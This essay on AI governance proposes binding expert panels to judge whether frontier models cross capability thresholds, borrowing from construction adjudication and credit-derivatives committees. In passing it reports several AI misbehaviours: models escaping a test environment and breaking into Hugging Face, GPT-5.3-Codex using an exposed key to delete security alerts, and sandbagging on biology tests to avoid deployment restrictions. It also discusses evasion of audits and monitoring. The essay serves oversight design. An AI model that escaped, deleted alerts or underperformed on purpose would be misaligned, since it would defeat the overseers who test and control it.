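Another argument about wording followed in July, after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also covers a model that can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026)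 reported that several safety experts thought the models had met this definition. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, agreed that they had on a plain reading, but noted that the flaws the models used might not cover "all severity levels".

"Many" and "hardened" are just as open to dispute. A better clause would specify a set of systems and how many of them the model has to break into. It should also let the panel consider real incidents, since an actual break-in is better evidence about real targets than a simulation. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

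### How sure should the panel be?

Suppose a panel thinks there is a probability *p* that a model has crossed a threshold. If it wrongly declares the threshold crossed, precautions delay a safe model, at a cost *A*. If it wrongly declares the threshold not crossed, a dangerous model goes out without precautions, at a cost *B*. The expected cost of answering "crossed" is (1 − *p*)*A*, and the expected cost of answering "not crossed" is *pB*. The panel should answer "crossed" when

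(1 − *p*)*A* < *pB*, which rearranges to *p* > *A*/(*A* + *B*).

If a missed crossing does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, *A* is 1, *B* is 9 and the standard is 10 per cent. At a probability of 40 per cent, answering "crossed" has an expected harm of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, against 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 for "not crossed". "More likely than not", the usual standard in civil courts, minimises expected harm only if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

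*A* is mostly lost sales and the loss to people who would have benefited from the model. Most dangerous models will not cause a catastrophe, so *B* is the cost of a catastrophe multiplied by the added chance of it happening. OpenAI's framework counts hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage as severe harm, which would include an attack that does $360 billion of damage. If releasing a dangerous model without precautions adds a 1 in 200 chance of such an attack, *B* is $1.8 billion. If a needless delay costs $200 million, the standard is 200/(200 + 1,800), or 10 per cent. But if the added chance is only 1 in 2,000, *B* falls to $180 million and the standard rises to 53 per cent.

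Nobody can estimate that added chance well, and the developer has a reason to guess low, since it bears much of *A* while the public bears most of *B*. A legislature or regulator should therefore set the costs after hearing from developers about what delay would cost them. It could instead set the percentage directly and avoid putting a dollar value on a pandemic. In a voluntary contract, the parties should at least publish the percentage and their reasons for it. The panel should not choose the percentage, because knowing virology does not help anyone decide how much delay is worth a given reduction in risk.

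The percentage should also depend on the consequence. Limiting a model to vetted customers for a month is much less burdensome than halting its development, which OpenAI's framework requires at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A more burdensome precaution should require a higher percentage, unless it also prevents greater harm.

A low standard produces many false alarms. If ten models each have a 15 per cent chance of having crossed the threshold, a panel using the 10 per cent standard will restrict all ten, and on average eight or nine of them will be below it. The panel should publish its probability beside its answer, so that customers and insurers do not read "crossed" as "proved dangerous". Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict tests can also reduce people's trust when a real danger appears.

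OpenAI already uses a low standard, though not a numerical one. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. On 6 August 2026 it reached a similar conclusion about whether Astra, then unreleased, met the Critical cyber threshold, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September, after more testing, it believed that Astra did meet the threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

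A panel that needed only a 10 per cent chance of a crossing might have made its finding by 6 August, while one that needed a crossing to be more likely than not might have waited until almost September. The phrase "cannot rule out" could mean a 2 per cent chance or a 40 per cent chance, so a developer could move from one standard to the other without anyone noticing.

### Who has to prove it?

The developer has the model, the test logs and the staff who ran the tests. If an outsider had to prove that the model had crossed the threshold, the developer could avoid that finding by disclosing as little as possible. The contract should therefore require the developer to supply the evidence and persuade the panel that the probability of a crossing is below the agreed standard.

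OpenAI has accepted part of this principle. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It described a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk, as something to work towards, because AI is harder to analyse rigorously than aviation or nuclear power.

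The burden of proof could be unfair in two ways. A developer cannot prove that nobody will ever find a dangerous use for its model, and demanding a long defence of a weak model would be wasteful. The contract can address the first problem by limiting the claim to be proved, for instance to what a skilled team could get the model to do in a month with a stated budget.

A screening test would spare developers of weak models from having to prove that their models fall below a capability threshold. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", test scores chosen in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to exceed them on all three of the company's cyber tests. Under a contract, a model with lower scores could count as below the capability threshold unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. Once a model exceeded the indicative thresholds,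 the developer would have to persuade the panel that it was still below the capability threshold.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a developer refuses access without adequate justification, and that disputes about access go to fast, independent mediation. How strong that inference is should depend on what the missing evidence could have shown. A missing record of office security should hardly affect a finding about biological capabilities, but a missing test of the model without safeguards might decide it.

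### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests). The judges did not know which group a sample came from.

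Four of the 77 AI users (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five of the other 76 (6.6 per cent). The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the others, although chance could explain this gap. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

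The trial was too small to give a firm answer. Its designers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent four times out of five would take about 320 people in each group, according to a standard formula.

A panel could draw opposite answers from the same data, depending on the question:

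| Question | Answer from the trial |
|---|---|
| Did significantly more AI users complete the core tasks? | No |
| Is AI more likely than not to help with a typical task? | Yes (85.5 per cent) |
| Is there more than a 10 per cent chance that AI at least doubles success at a typical task? | Yes (about 13 per cent) |
| Is there more than a 10 per cent chance that AI at least doubles completion of the core tasks? | No (about 7 per cent) |

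The last two percentages are approximations based on the published ranges, and they assume a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The same method closely reproduces the 85.5 per cent that Hong and colleagues calculated. With a 10 per cent standard, the finding depends on whether the contract says "a typical task" or "the core tasks".

A panel could conclude that the models of mid-2025 did not make this work easy for novices, since about 95 per cent of the AI users failed to complete the core tasks. It could not rule out that the models helped, and it could say even less about later models or more practised users. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI. They did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, so the trial left out some of the difficulties of making a weapon. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

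The trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out the following February, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex. A panel judging a newer model could use the trial as a baseline and reuse its design, but would need new evidence about the model itself. Benchmark scores are a poor substitute, because the 2025 models beat experts on some biology tests yet helped novices only modestly in the laboratory. A faster trial could record how far each participant gets, which gives some information about people who never finish. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored.

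### Why test scores can mislead

A model may score poorly only because the testers did not draw out its full ability. OpenAI therefore treats any one-off test as a lower limit on what a model can do. On one biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking declined all or part of 30 per cent of the questions, which made it look less capable. OpenAI counts such refusals as successes when it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. A panel should either do the same or test a version that does not refuse.

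Results also depend on the number of attempts allowed. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 tries. A model that succeeds one time in ten would pass 81 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^16). This is a reasonable measure if an attacker can keep trying, but a poor measure of consistency, which OpenAI also considers necessary for High cyber capability.

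Even a pass can be open to interpretation. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex was supposed to avoid setting off security alerts. It set them off, found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and then completed the task. OpenAI removed the key and, when the model failed without it, recorded a fail. For a threshold about real attacks, the unplanned route should count, because real networks also contain mistakes like the exposed key.

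Different testers can rank the same models differently. OpenAI ran 11 of its network scenarios on both GPT-5.3-Codex, which passed ten, and the older GPT-5.2 Thinking, which passed seven. In Irregular's simulated network attacks, the older model had the higher success rate, 100 per cent against 86 per cent. Irregular ran the older model with different supporting software, which may explain part of the gap. A panel that relied on only one of these suites would have missed the disagreement.

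A model may also recognise a test and perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on biology or chemistry questions. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI's framework calls for tests that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of the model's capability. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and the panel suspects deliberate mistakes on 10 others, the panel should use a score of 70.

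### How much access does a panel need?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can support. The authors call their cost estimates very uncertain, and their dates for the upper levels assume large investments:

| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | What it can still miss | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
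| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through an interface, and some internal documents | Abilities that need skilled prompting; any deliberate concealment | Available in January 2026 |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, sample logs, staff interviews, and the power to remove safeguards | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
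| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, relevant internal communications and continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The levels concern a company's safety practices as a whole, so a panel judging one capability would have to adapt them.

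A panel needs less access to find that a model has crossed a threshold than to find that it has not. If testers with level 1 access get a model to carry out a dangerous task and can repeat the result, more documents are unlikely to change the finding. But three weeks of failed attempts may mean only that the testers were not skilled enough. A binding finding that a model is below a severe threshold should therefore require at least level 2 access, including a version without safeguards. The extra cost is small compared with that of a $200 million delay. The levels do not fit every case neatly. For example, METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic included staff interviews and internal data but no use of the unreleased models.

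Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditors may examine a well-behaved public product and miss a riskier internal model. At level 2, auditors would use statistical signatures to confirm that the model they tested is the one the company deploys. The panel should also ask for a list of the developer's other models and how much computing power each used. It should state the assumptions behind its finding, so that the finding does not stay in force after a new tool or a weaker filter makes it outdated.

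Secrecy need not prevent any of this. The panel could work at the developer's offices on monitored computers, with only a few members seeing the most sensitive files. OpenAI's framework lets the company redact what it publishes to protect safety or intellectual property, but neither reason justifies giving the panel the redacted copy. If the developer still withholds a passage, the panel should record its subject and whether it could have changed the answer.

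### Are binding findings premature?

The owner and contractor of a power station agree on the performance test in advance. The contract can specify the instruments and the length of the test, and engineers know roughly how accurate the result will be. Two competent teams should get nearly the same number, and the turbine will not underperform because it is being tested.

AI has few tests like this, and even a simple calculation can cause problems. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed common limits on training, based partly on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 700 on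 a logarithmic scale. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, the first scores 0.70 per token and the second 0.56. Pachocki expects transformative abilities at scores of around 0.68 to 0.70, so the second score would wrongly suggest a far more advanced model. Dividing by the number of characters instead would correct this, much as the power station's table corrects for temperature, but developers would have to agree on the method and the passage.

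There is a reasonable case for waiting until such methods exist. Gekker and colleagues want thresholds clear enough that experts who see the results can agree on whether they have been crossed, and many current thresholds are not that clear. A binding yes-or-no answer also hides uncertainty. Once a contract names a test, developers can train their models to do well or badly on it, and a court may enforce a result that most researchers no longer believe.

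Each time a developer releases a model, someone decides whether it has crossed a capability threshold, even when the tests are poor. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex using three cyber tests that it acknowledged had limitations, and it interpreted its own ambiguous sentence about safeguards. An independent panel would have had the same poor tests, but it would not have been judging its own product. Waiting for better tests leaves the decision with the developer.

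A mistake in a binding determination carries more authority than a developer's internal mistake and is harder to correct, so it makes sense to start with questions that a panel can test quickly and precautions that a developer can reverse. Cyber thresholds are the best candidates because a panel can run many simulated attacks in a few days, while biological thresholds need slower trials with people. Anthropic's AI-research threshold should wait until the contract specifies the baseline.

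When tests are weak, there will still be some models that a panel can neither clear nor confidently call dangerous. Under a 10 per cent standard, many of these will count as having crossed the threshold, including some that are safe. That is a drawback, but it also gives developers a reason to pay for better tests.

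## How should the experts be chosen, and how should they vote?

When tests leave a model's status unclear, competent experts will disagree, and the finding may depend on who sits on the panel. A company that picks the experts can then influence the finding almost as much as if it made the decision itself. The usual methods of appointment assume that the two sides want different findings, as a builder and an owner do. But a developer and the cloud company that sells its model may both want the release to go ahead, in which case some methods that work well in construction work badly.

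### Six methods of appointment

The simplest method is for the parties to agree on an expert. This is quick when they are on good terms, but either can stall. With AI, the greater danger is that two companies quickly agree on someone lenient. They could also drop a stricter method in their contract, since parties can override the agreed appointment procedure and choose another, as Woudman (2016) notes in *Independent expert determination*, a standard published by the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS). A clause meant to protect the public should require an outside body's consent to any such change.

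Under another common method, each side names one member and a third person chairs. FIDIC's three-member dispute boards use a version of this. Each side gets someone it trusts to understand its case, but that person may also favour it. If each nominee votes for the side that named them, the chair alone decides the outcome, even though the parties are paying for three experts. If both companies want the release, two of the three experts may have decided how to vote before they see the evidence.

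An appointing body can choose the experts instead. According to RICS's *Application for dispute resolver explanatory notes* (2023), RICS normally picks from its own panel, and it considers either party's views on whom to appoint but makes its own decision. It has to name a construction adjudicator within five days. Under ICC's *Rules for the Appointment of Experts and Neutrals*, ICC's choice is binding. A party can comment on what a candidate discloses, or pay $5,000 to lodge an objection later, but it has no veto. An appointing body may not know the field, however. Neither RICS nor ICC specialises in testing AI models, so either would need advice on who does it well.

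Some contracts let each side strike names from a list of candidates. Suppose a list has three strict, three moderate and three lenient candidates, and each side can strike three. A builder and an owner with opposite interests will remove the strict and lenient candidates, leaving the moderates. Two companies that both want a release can remove all the strict and moderate candidates, leaving only the lenient ones.

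The parties can also set up a standing panel before any dispute arises. In RICS's *Conflict Avoidance Process* (2025), the parties work with RICS to list suitable experts for a project, and a smaller panel comes from that list when needed. Members get to know the project, but they may grow friendly with the people they see most often, or avoid unwelcome findings because they want another term.

A random draw from a vetted pool is the hardest method to manipulate because nobody chooses the members, but it can produce an unsuitable panel. If four people in a pool of 20 are biologists, a draw of five will include no biologist 28 per cent of the time. Drawing separately from each speciality solves this, provided the pool has enough people in each.

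### How a party can block or steer an appointment

In the first adjudication between Siemens and Eurocom, its subcontractor at two London Underground stations, the adjudicator found that Eurocom owed Siemens about £35,000. Over a year later, Eurocom's representative asked RICS to appoint an adjudicator for a larger claim. The form asked whether any adjudicators had a conflict of interest, and he named 13 people, including the one who had found against Eurocom. He later admitted that he largely used this box as "a pre-emptive rejection list". RICS appointed someone else, who awarded Eurocom about £1.6 million.

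In *Eurocom Ltd v Siemens Plc* (2014), the High Court refused to enforce the award without a trial. Mr Justice Ramsey found a very strong preliminary case that the representative had made the false statement deliberately or recklessly. He held that such a statement makes the appointment void, whether or not it deceived RICS. Siemens could probably have corrected the statement in time if RICS had sent it the form, but the judge held that fairness did not require RICS to do so.

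A builder in Harrogate found another way to exclude an adjudicator. The adjudicator had decided one dispute in the builder's favour and then two against it, and the builder did not pay his fees for those two. When it applied for a new adjudicator, it listed him as conflicted because of a "dispute over payment". The new adjudicator awarded the builder £132,885. In *RNJM Limited v Purpose Social Homes Limited* (2025), the other side argued that there was no dispute, only an unpaid bill. Summarising the law, Judge Kelly noted that even a materially incomplete statement can be a misrepresentation, and that a nominating body needs to be warned only about a clear conflict of interest.

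A developer could copy this tactic, so it should pay the panel's fees in advance into an account it does not control. Paying in advance would also stop it from blocking an appointment by not paying, since ICC may stop work if a fee is unpaid. The clause should set a short deadline for any joint choice, after which the appointing body chooses, as ICC does in the proceedings it administers.

A developer could also steer the appointment by writing qualifications into the contract that only a few friendly experts have. If ICC cannot find an expert with the agreed qualifications, it may ask the parties to relax them or to accept several experts who together have them. A party could refuse, so the appointing body should have the power to relax the qualifications itself.

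A party that claims an expert has a conflict of interest should send the claim and its evidence to the other side and to any outside body with a right to challenge the finding. Requests based only on preference should be ignored. The law firm Mills & Reeve quotes a solicitors' association that ignores requests to exclude particular adjudicators unless there is a genuine legal conflict. The clause should also stop a party from letting an unwelcome appointment lapse and applying again, which Eurocom's representative said he would otherwise have done. RICS normally sends later disputes on a contract to the same adjudicator, and a panel assessing AI capabilities should likewise keep a question until it has answered it.

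*Eurocom* leaves open whether a developer that lied about conflicts could, after an unwelcome finding, argue that its own lie made the appointment void. A court would probably reject this argument, but the contract should say that only the other side or the outside body can use the lie to have the finding set aside.

### The skills a panel needs

A capability panel needs someone who knows how to draw out a model's full ability and recognise when the model is underperforming. It needs a specialist in the hazard, such as a virologist or a penetration tester. It needs a statistician to judge small trials and decide how to handle dropouts. It also needs legal advice, because a finding that departs from the panel's instructions may not be binding.

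One person might have enough of these skills for a simple cyber question. A security researcher who designs tests for AI models could cover both the hazard and the testing, with a lawyer on call, and that would be enough to screen a minor update. A biological threshold needs a panel of several people, because few virologists know how to get the best out of a language model and few model testers can judge whether a laboratory protocol would work.

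A panel of five voting members would be reasonable: two model testers, two hazard specialists and a statistician. The testers and the statistician could serve on every case, and the hazard specialists could change with the threshold. If the contract defines its terms properly, a lawyer can advise without a vote. Members who know little about a question may follow the specialists, so the panel should record which members formed their own view of each issue.

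An evaluator such as METR could serve as the expert instead. It would bring many of these skills together, but its staff would share an employer and probably a way of thinking. A panel of five individuals could not run a large trial without help. Woudman warns that experts must not delegate their work without the parties' consent, so the contract should let the panel hire testers and state that the members still decide.

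RICS's *Criteria for Inclusion on the President's Panel of Independent Experts* (2024) require candidates to have ten years' experience since qualifying, provide references from outside their firm, complete a two-day course with a written assignment, and attend an interview. Members must then do at least 20 extra hours of dispute resolution training each year and be reassessed regularly. Most of this would suit a panel of AI experts, but the ten-year rule would exclude many of the best model testers, because their field is less than ten years old. RICS also wants people with current experience of their market, but in AI many of them work for developers or hope to, which creates conflicts of interest.

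A better test of competence would give candidates the early evidence about an older model whose abilities later became clear. They would state how likely they think it is that the model had crossed a threshold, and the appointing body would compare their answers with what people later learned. Nobody knows how often AI experts get such questions right, and the test would provide a first estimate.

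### The credit derivatives committees

Committees in the financial industry have given binding yes-or-no findings on credit default swaps since 2009. These swaps resemble insurance against a borrower's default. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if there is a "credit event", such as bankruptcy or a missed payment. If an auction then prices the borrower's debt at 40 per cent of its face value, the seller of a $10 million swap pays the remaining 60 per cent, or $6 million.

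Before 2009, each buyer of credit protection had to send notices to its seller, and the two could disagree about whether a credit event had happened. Many firms had bought protection on a borrower from one company and sold it to another, so one dispute could hold up a chain of payments. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, therefore set up five regional Determinations Committees, whose decisions bind everyone who has traded on the standard terms.

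The law firm Linklaters reviewed the system in *The Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), a report for ISDA. Each committee has places for ten dealers, mostly large banks, and five investors. ISDA's *Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees Rules* (2023) rank the dealers by how much they trade. By April 2024, most of the committees had only nine dealers and three investors, partly because members feared lawsuits and criticism. Clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers, attend but cannot vote.

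Any party to a standard trade can submit a question, and a committee takes it up if enough members agree. The committee uses only information it can make public. The committees handled 142 questions in the five years before the review. They answered about 20 per cent within a week and 57 per cent within 30 days, but some took several months. Most of the people Linklaters consulted thought the answers were generally right, although nine of the consulted firms were committee members.

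A committee needs at least 80 per cent of the votes to declare a credit event. ISDA (2012) explained that this meant 12 out of 15 votes and was intended to stop either buyers or sellers from controlling the result. If a committee falls short, the question goes to three independent reviewers, who hear written and oral arguments and make a binding decision. The committees had used this procedure only four times by April 2024. According to GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street*, the committee could not reach 80 per cent on whether a government intervention at the Portuguese bank Novo Banco was a credit event, so the question went to reviewers. Jones Day's *Important Guidance On Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (2025) reports that another group of reviewers acted on 15 December 2025.

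The main criticism is that members may have money at stake in the decision. A bank that has sold protection on a borrower loses money if the committee declares a credit event. Linklaters quotes the legal scholar Dan Awrey, who feared dealers might "vote their book" (vote for whatever benefits their own trades) or exchange favours across cases. Since 2016, members have had to keep written policies for managing conflicts, but the rules still let the person voting know the firm's position. Linklaters found no evidence that self-interest had changed a decision, but it considered conflicts of interest the greatest risk to the system, and most of the regulators it interviewed named them as their main concern.

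Linklaters suggested adding independent voting members, ideally three, so that together they could block an 80 per cent majority. Three would fall just short if they joined the 12 existing members, because 12 votes out of 15 is exactly 80 per cent. Linklaters also suggested letting a simple majority send hard questions to an independent panel. The regulators preferred to send the panel nearly all questions about credit events, while Linklaters wanted to give it a smaller role at first and expand that role if the panel worked well.

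A similar committee of AI developers would be a mistake. Credit traders take both sides of the market, so some members usually gain from each possible decision. AI developers all benefit from lenient thresholds, except when a finding would delay a rival. The public bears much of the risk but would have no seat, so an 80 per cent voting rule could not protect its interests.

Two other parts of the system are worth copying. When a committee is split, the question goes to independent people, so deadlock does not count as "no". ISDA's *Charter for the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee* (2025) also created a body that can change the committees' rules but cannot take part in their decisions. The people who define an AI threshold should likewise stay out of individual findings, because otherwise they could adjust the definition to suit a particular model.

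The pool of outside reviewers is very small, though. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *External Review Panel List* (2025) has six names for the Americas and four, all senior barristers, for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. There are only four ways to choose three people from four, so a party that wanted to prepare for or influence the reviewers could largely predict the result of a random draw.

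### How many votes?

Suppose a panel has five independent members, each of whom is right 70 per cent of the time, whether or not the model has crossed the threshold. A simple majority is right when three, four or all five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

So the five-member panel is right about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for one expert. A panel of three would be right 78 per cent of the time, a panel of seven 87 per cent and a panel of nine 90 per cent. Each extra pair of members improves accuracy by less, while the cost and the difficulty of finding people keep rising.

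An 80 per cent rule would require four votes out of five to declare a crossing. False declarations would become rare, but the panel would miss almost half of the real crossings. The last two columns below give the expected harm per model when a missed crossing does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, which counts as 1:

| Votes needed to declare a crossing | Real crossings detected | Safe models wrongly declared | Harm if half the models have crossed | Harm if one in ten has crossed |
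|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 97% | 47% | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 3 of 5 | 84% | 16% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| 4 of 5 | 53% | 3% | 2.14 | 0.45 |

Given these harms, requiring four votes does the least harm only if fewer than about one model in 22 has crossed the threshold. That is unlikely if a screening test has already removed the weak models. Requiring two votes does the least harm if more than about one in five has crossed.

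These figures assume that members vote for the answer they think more likely. If the contract sets a 10 per cent standard of proof, each member instead decides whether the probability of a crossing is above 10 per cent. That standard already accounts for missing a crossing being worse than wrongly finding one. Reducing the number of votes needed to find a crossing would count that difference twice, and requiring four votes would partly cancel the effect of the standard.

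Each member should write down a probability, and the panel should use the median. If the five probabilities are 4, 8, 15, 30 and 60 per cent, the median is 15 per cent, which is above the 10 per cent standard, so the panel declares a crossing. This method always gives the same answer as a simple majority vote in which every member applies that standard. Under a four-vote rule, the same panel would not declare a crossing, even though one member thought a crossing more likely than not.

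Members should write down their first probabilities privately, before discussing the case. The committees publish votes by name, and some people told Linklaters that members were reluctant to vote with the minority because others in the market had criticised those who did or accused them of self-interest. An AI panel could publish all five probabilities and the reasons for each without naming the members. This would show how close the decision was and protect members from pressure. If the panel clears a severe-risk model by only three to two, the model should go automatically to the second group of experts.

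### When the experts make the same mistake

The 84 per cent figure assumes that members make mistakes independently. Suppose the evidence is misleading in one case out of five, perhaps because the model hid its ability or the testers used poor prompts. Each member is right 30 per cent of the time in those cases and 80 per cent of the time in the others, which still averages 70 per cent (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 80). But a simple majority of five is now right only 79 per cent of the time, and no number of extra members could bring it to 81, because most members tend to be wrong together in the misleading cases. If four votes are required, false declarations rise from 3 to 11 per cent.

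Shared training can have the same effect, since experts who learned the same methods tend to overlook the same things. Colleagues may defer to a senior person or avoid a finding that would embarrass their employer. Even experts from different organisations are not independent if they all rely on the developer's test report.

More varied evidence would help more than a larger panel. Two teams could test the model separately, with different prompts and software, and report before seeing each other's results. Test suites can produce conflicting results, as OpenAI's and Irregular's did for GPT-5.3-Codex. The contract should also limit each organisation to one voting member and require each panel to include someone from outside the small field of AI testing. A specialist in aircraft safety or drug trials might question an assumption that the other members share.

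### Expertise and political legitimacy

Five skilled experts may judge a model well, but other companies and the public still need a reason to accept their authority. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, faced this problem in designing a UN panel to assess AI's risks and opportunities. The UN General Assembly would elect a council of 40 states, which would approve a committee of 15 to 20 experts proposed by the Secretary-General. People employed by industry or government, or earning significant consulting income from either, could not join the committee, but former employees could. Because companies know the most about new systems, each of four working groups could include up to three experts with industry ties.

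The experts would write an annual report, and their text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to amend it. Any state could add a footnote of dissent. Morse and colleagues accept some political influence because they think governments are more likely to use a report they helped approve. Because the council would need only a two-thirds vote, rather than the consensus that the UN's climate panel requires, one state could not delay publication.

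This is a sensible compromise for a broad report that reaches no verdict on any company. It would not work for a finding on a particular model, because 27 of the 40 states could change "crossed" to "not crossed" without testing anything. The experts would also aim to include every credible position, even though a binding finding can state only one.

Political representatives should have their say earlier, when they approve the pool of experts and set thresholds based on how much risk the public should accept. The experts then decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Footnotes of dissent could remain, since they let a government or company object publicly without changing the panel's decision. Industry specialists could explain new systems to the panel but should not vote.

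### A contract between two companies, and a rule for an industry

For a contract between two companies, an appointing body should choose a standing panel from a vetted pool when the companies sign. The companies could object to members with real conflicts of interest, but they could not veto or strike anyone else, because both companies may want the same answer. At ICC's basic rate of $5,000 per appointment, filing for five experts would cost $25,000, far less than the $200 million a delay might cost. The members' own fees would be much larger than the filing fees. A three-member panel would be enough for precautions that the developer can easily reverse.

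An industry-wide rule needs more protection against influence, because every developer would have a reason to lobby whoever made the appointments. A public body should approve the pool of experts, and a random draw within each speciality should fill the seats. Members could serve for two years, with about half replaced each year. The panel would then keep its knowledge of the developers, but no company would know far in advance who would judge its next model.

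One panel for all developers would also make findings more consistent than a separate panel for each. Linklaters reports that the credit committees are not bound by their earlier decisions but usually follow them, and it thinks an independent panel could do the same. An AI panel should explain any departure from an earlier finding, so that a developer can tell whether its model is different or the panel has changed its mind. Five seats with a reserve for each would require at least ten qualified people free of serious conflicts, and many more to make the draw unpredictable. If a speciality has too few qualified people, the public body should fund training and recruit from neighbouring fields before it makes the findings binding.

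## Which conflicts of interest should disqualify an expert?

Most people who can test a frontier model well have worked for a developer, taken money connected with one or needed its permission to do their research. Disqualifying all of them could leave nobody to appoint, but without any exclusions a developer's friends could judge its models. The contract therefore has to specify which connections disqualify an expert and which the expert need only disclose. English law leaves much of this to the parties because it demands less of experts than of arbitrators.

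### What English law requires

Actual bias means a decision-maker favoured one side. Apparent bias means a fair-minded, informed observer would see a real possibility of bias, whether or not there was any. Disclosure is a separate duty to tell the parties about connections that might worry them, so that they can object before the decision.

The usual test for disqualifying an expert is actual bias. In *Macro v Thompson (No 3)*, a 1990s case about auditors who had valued a company's shares, Mr Justice Robert Walker held that the valuer had to be partial in fact, and that seeming partial was not enough. Auditors and architects often have long relationships with one side, and he thought worrying about appearances might stop them from giving frank advice. But actual bias is very hard to prove. Even a panel member who hopes to work for a developer may not know whether that hope affected the finding.

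The word "independent" in the contract can make the test stricter. CMS's *Previous valuation of same property by the same valuer* describes *Hopkinson v Hickton* (2016), in which a settlement required an "independent valuer" to value some land. The surveyor had overseen a valuation of the same land a few years before, but realised this only when he read the parties' submissions. The Court of Appeal asked whether, on the day he was appointed, a connection with a party or the property, or an interest in the outcome, objectively created a real risk of partiality. This test did not require proof of actual bias. The surveyor met it, mainly because he had not remembered the earlier valuation when he was appointed.

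An AI contract should require experts to remain independent until the panel issues its finding, not just when they are appointed. The developer is most likely to offer an expert a job during the review, when its staff meet the experts every day.

Arbitrators also have to avoid apparent bias. In *Halliburton v Chubb* (2020), the chairman of an arbitration between Halliburton and its insurer over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill accepted an appointment from the insurer in a different company's claim over the same spill, without telling Halliburton. The UK Supreme Court held that he had a legal duty to disclose the appointment, but it did not remove him. It found that an informed observer would not have seen a real possibility of bias, partly because the law on disclosure had been unclear at the time.

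The Arbitration Act 2025 has since made disclosure a statutory duty for arbitrators. From when they are first approached until the end of the case, they must disclose anything that might reasonably cause justifiable doubts about their impartiality, including facts they ought to have known. The Act does not cover experts. The ICC's rules require experts to make a similar disclosure before appointment, but a contract that doesn't adopt such rules may not require any disclosure.

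A contract for AI determinations should copy the arbitrators' standard on apparent bias and disclosure. The drawback is that a developer could know of a minor connection, say nothing, and complain only after losing. Arbitration law deals with this by making a party object promptly or lose the right to object, unless it could not reasonably have discovered the problem earlier. The same rule would work for the two companies in an AI contract, but it should not bind the outside body that represents the public until that body has also received the disclosure.

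### Cofely and the repeat appointments

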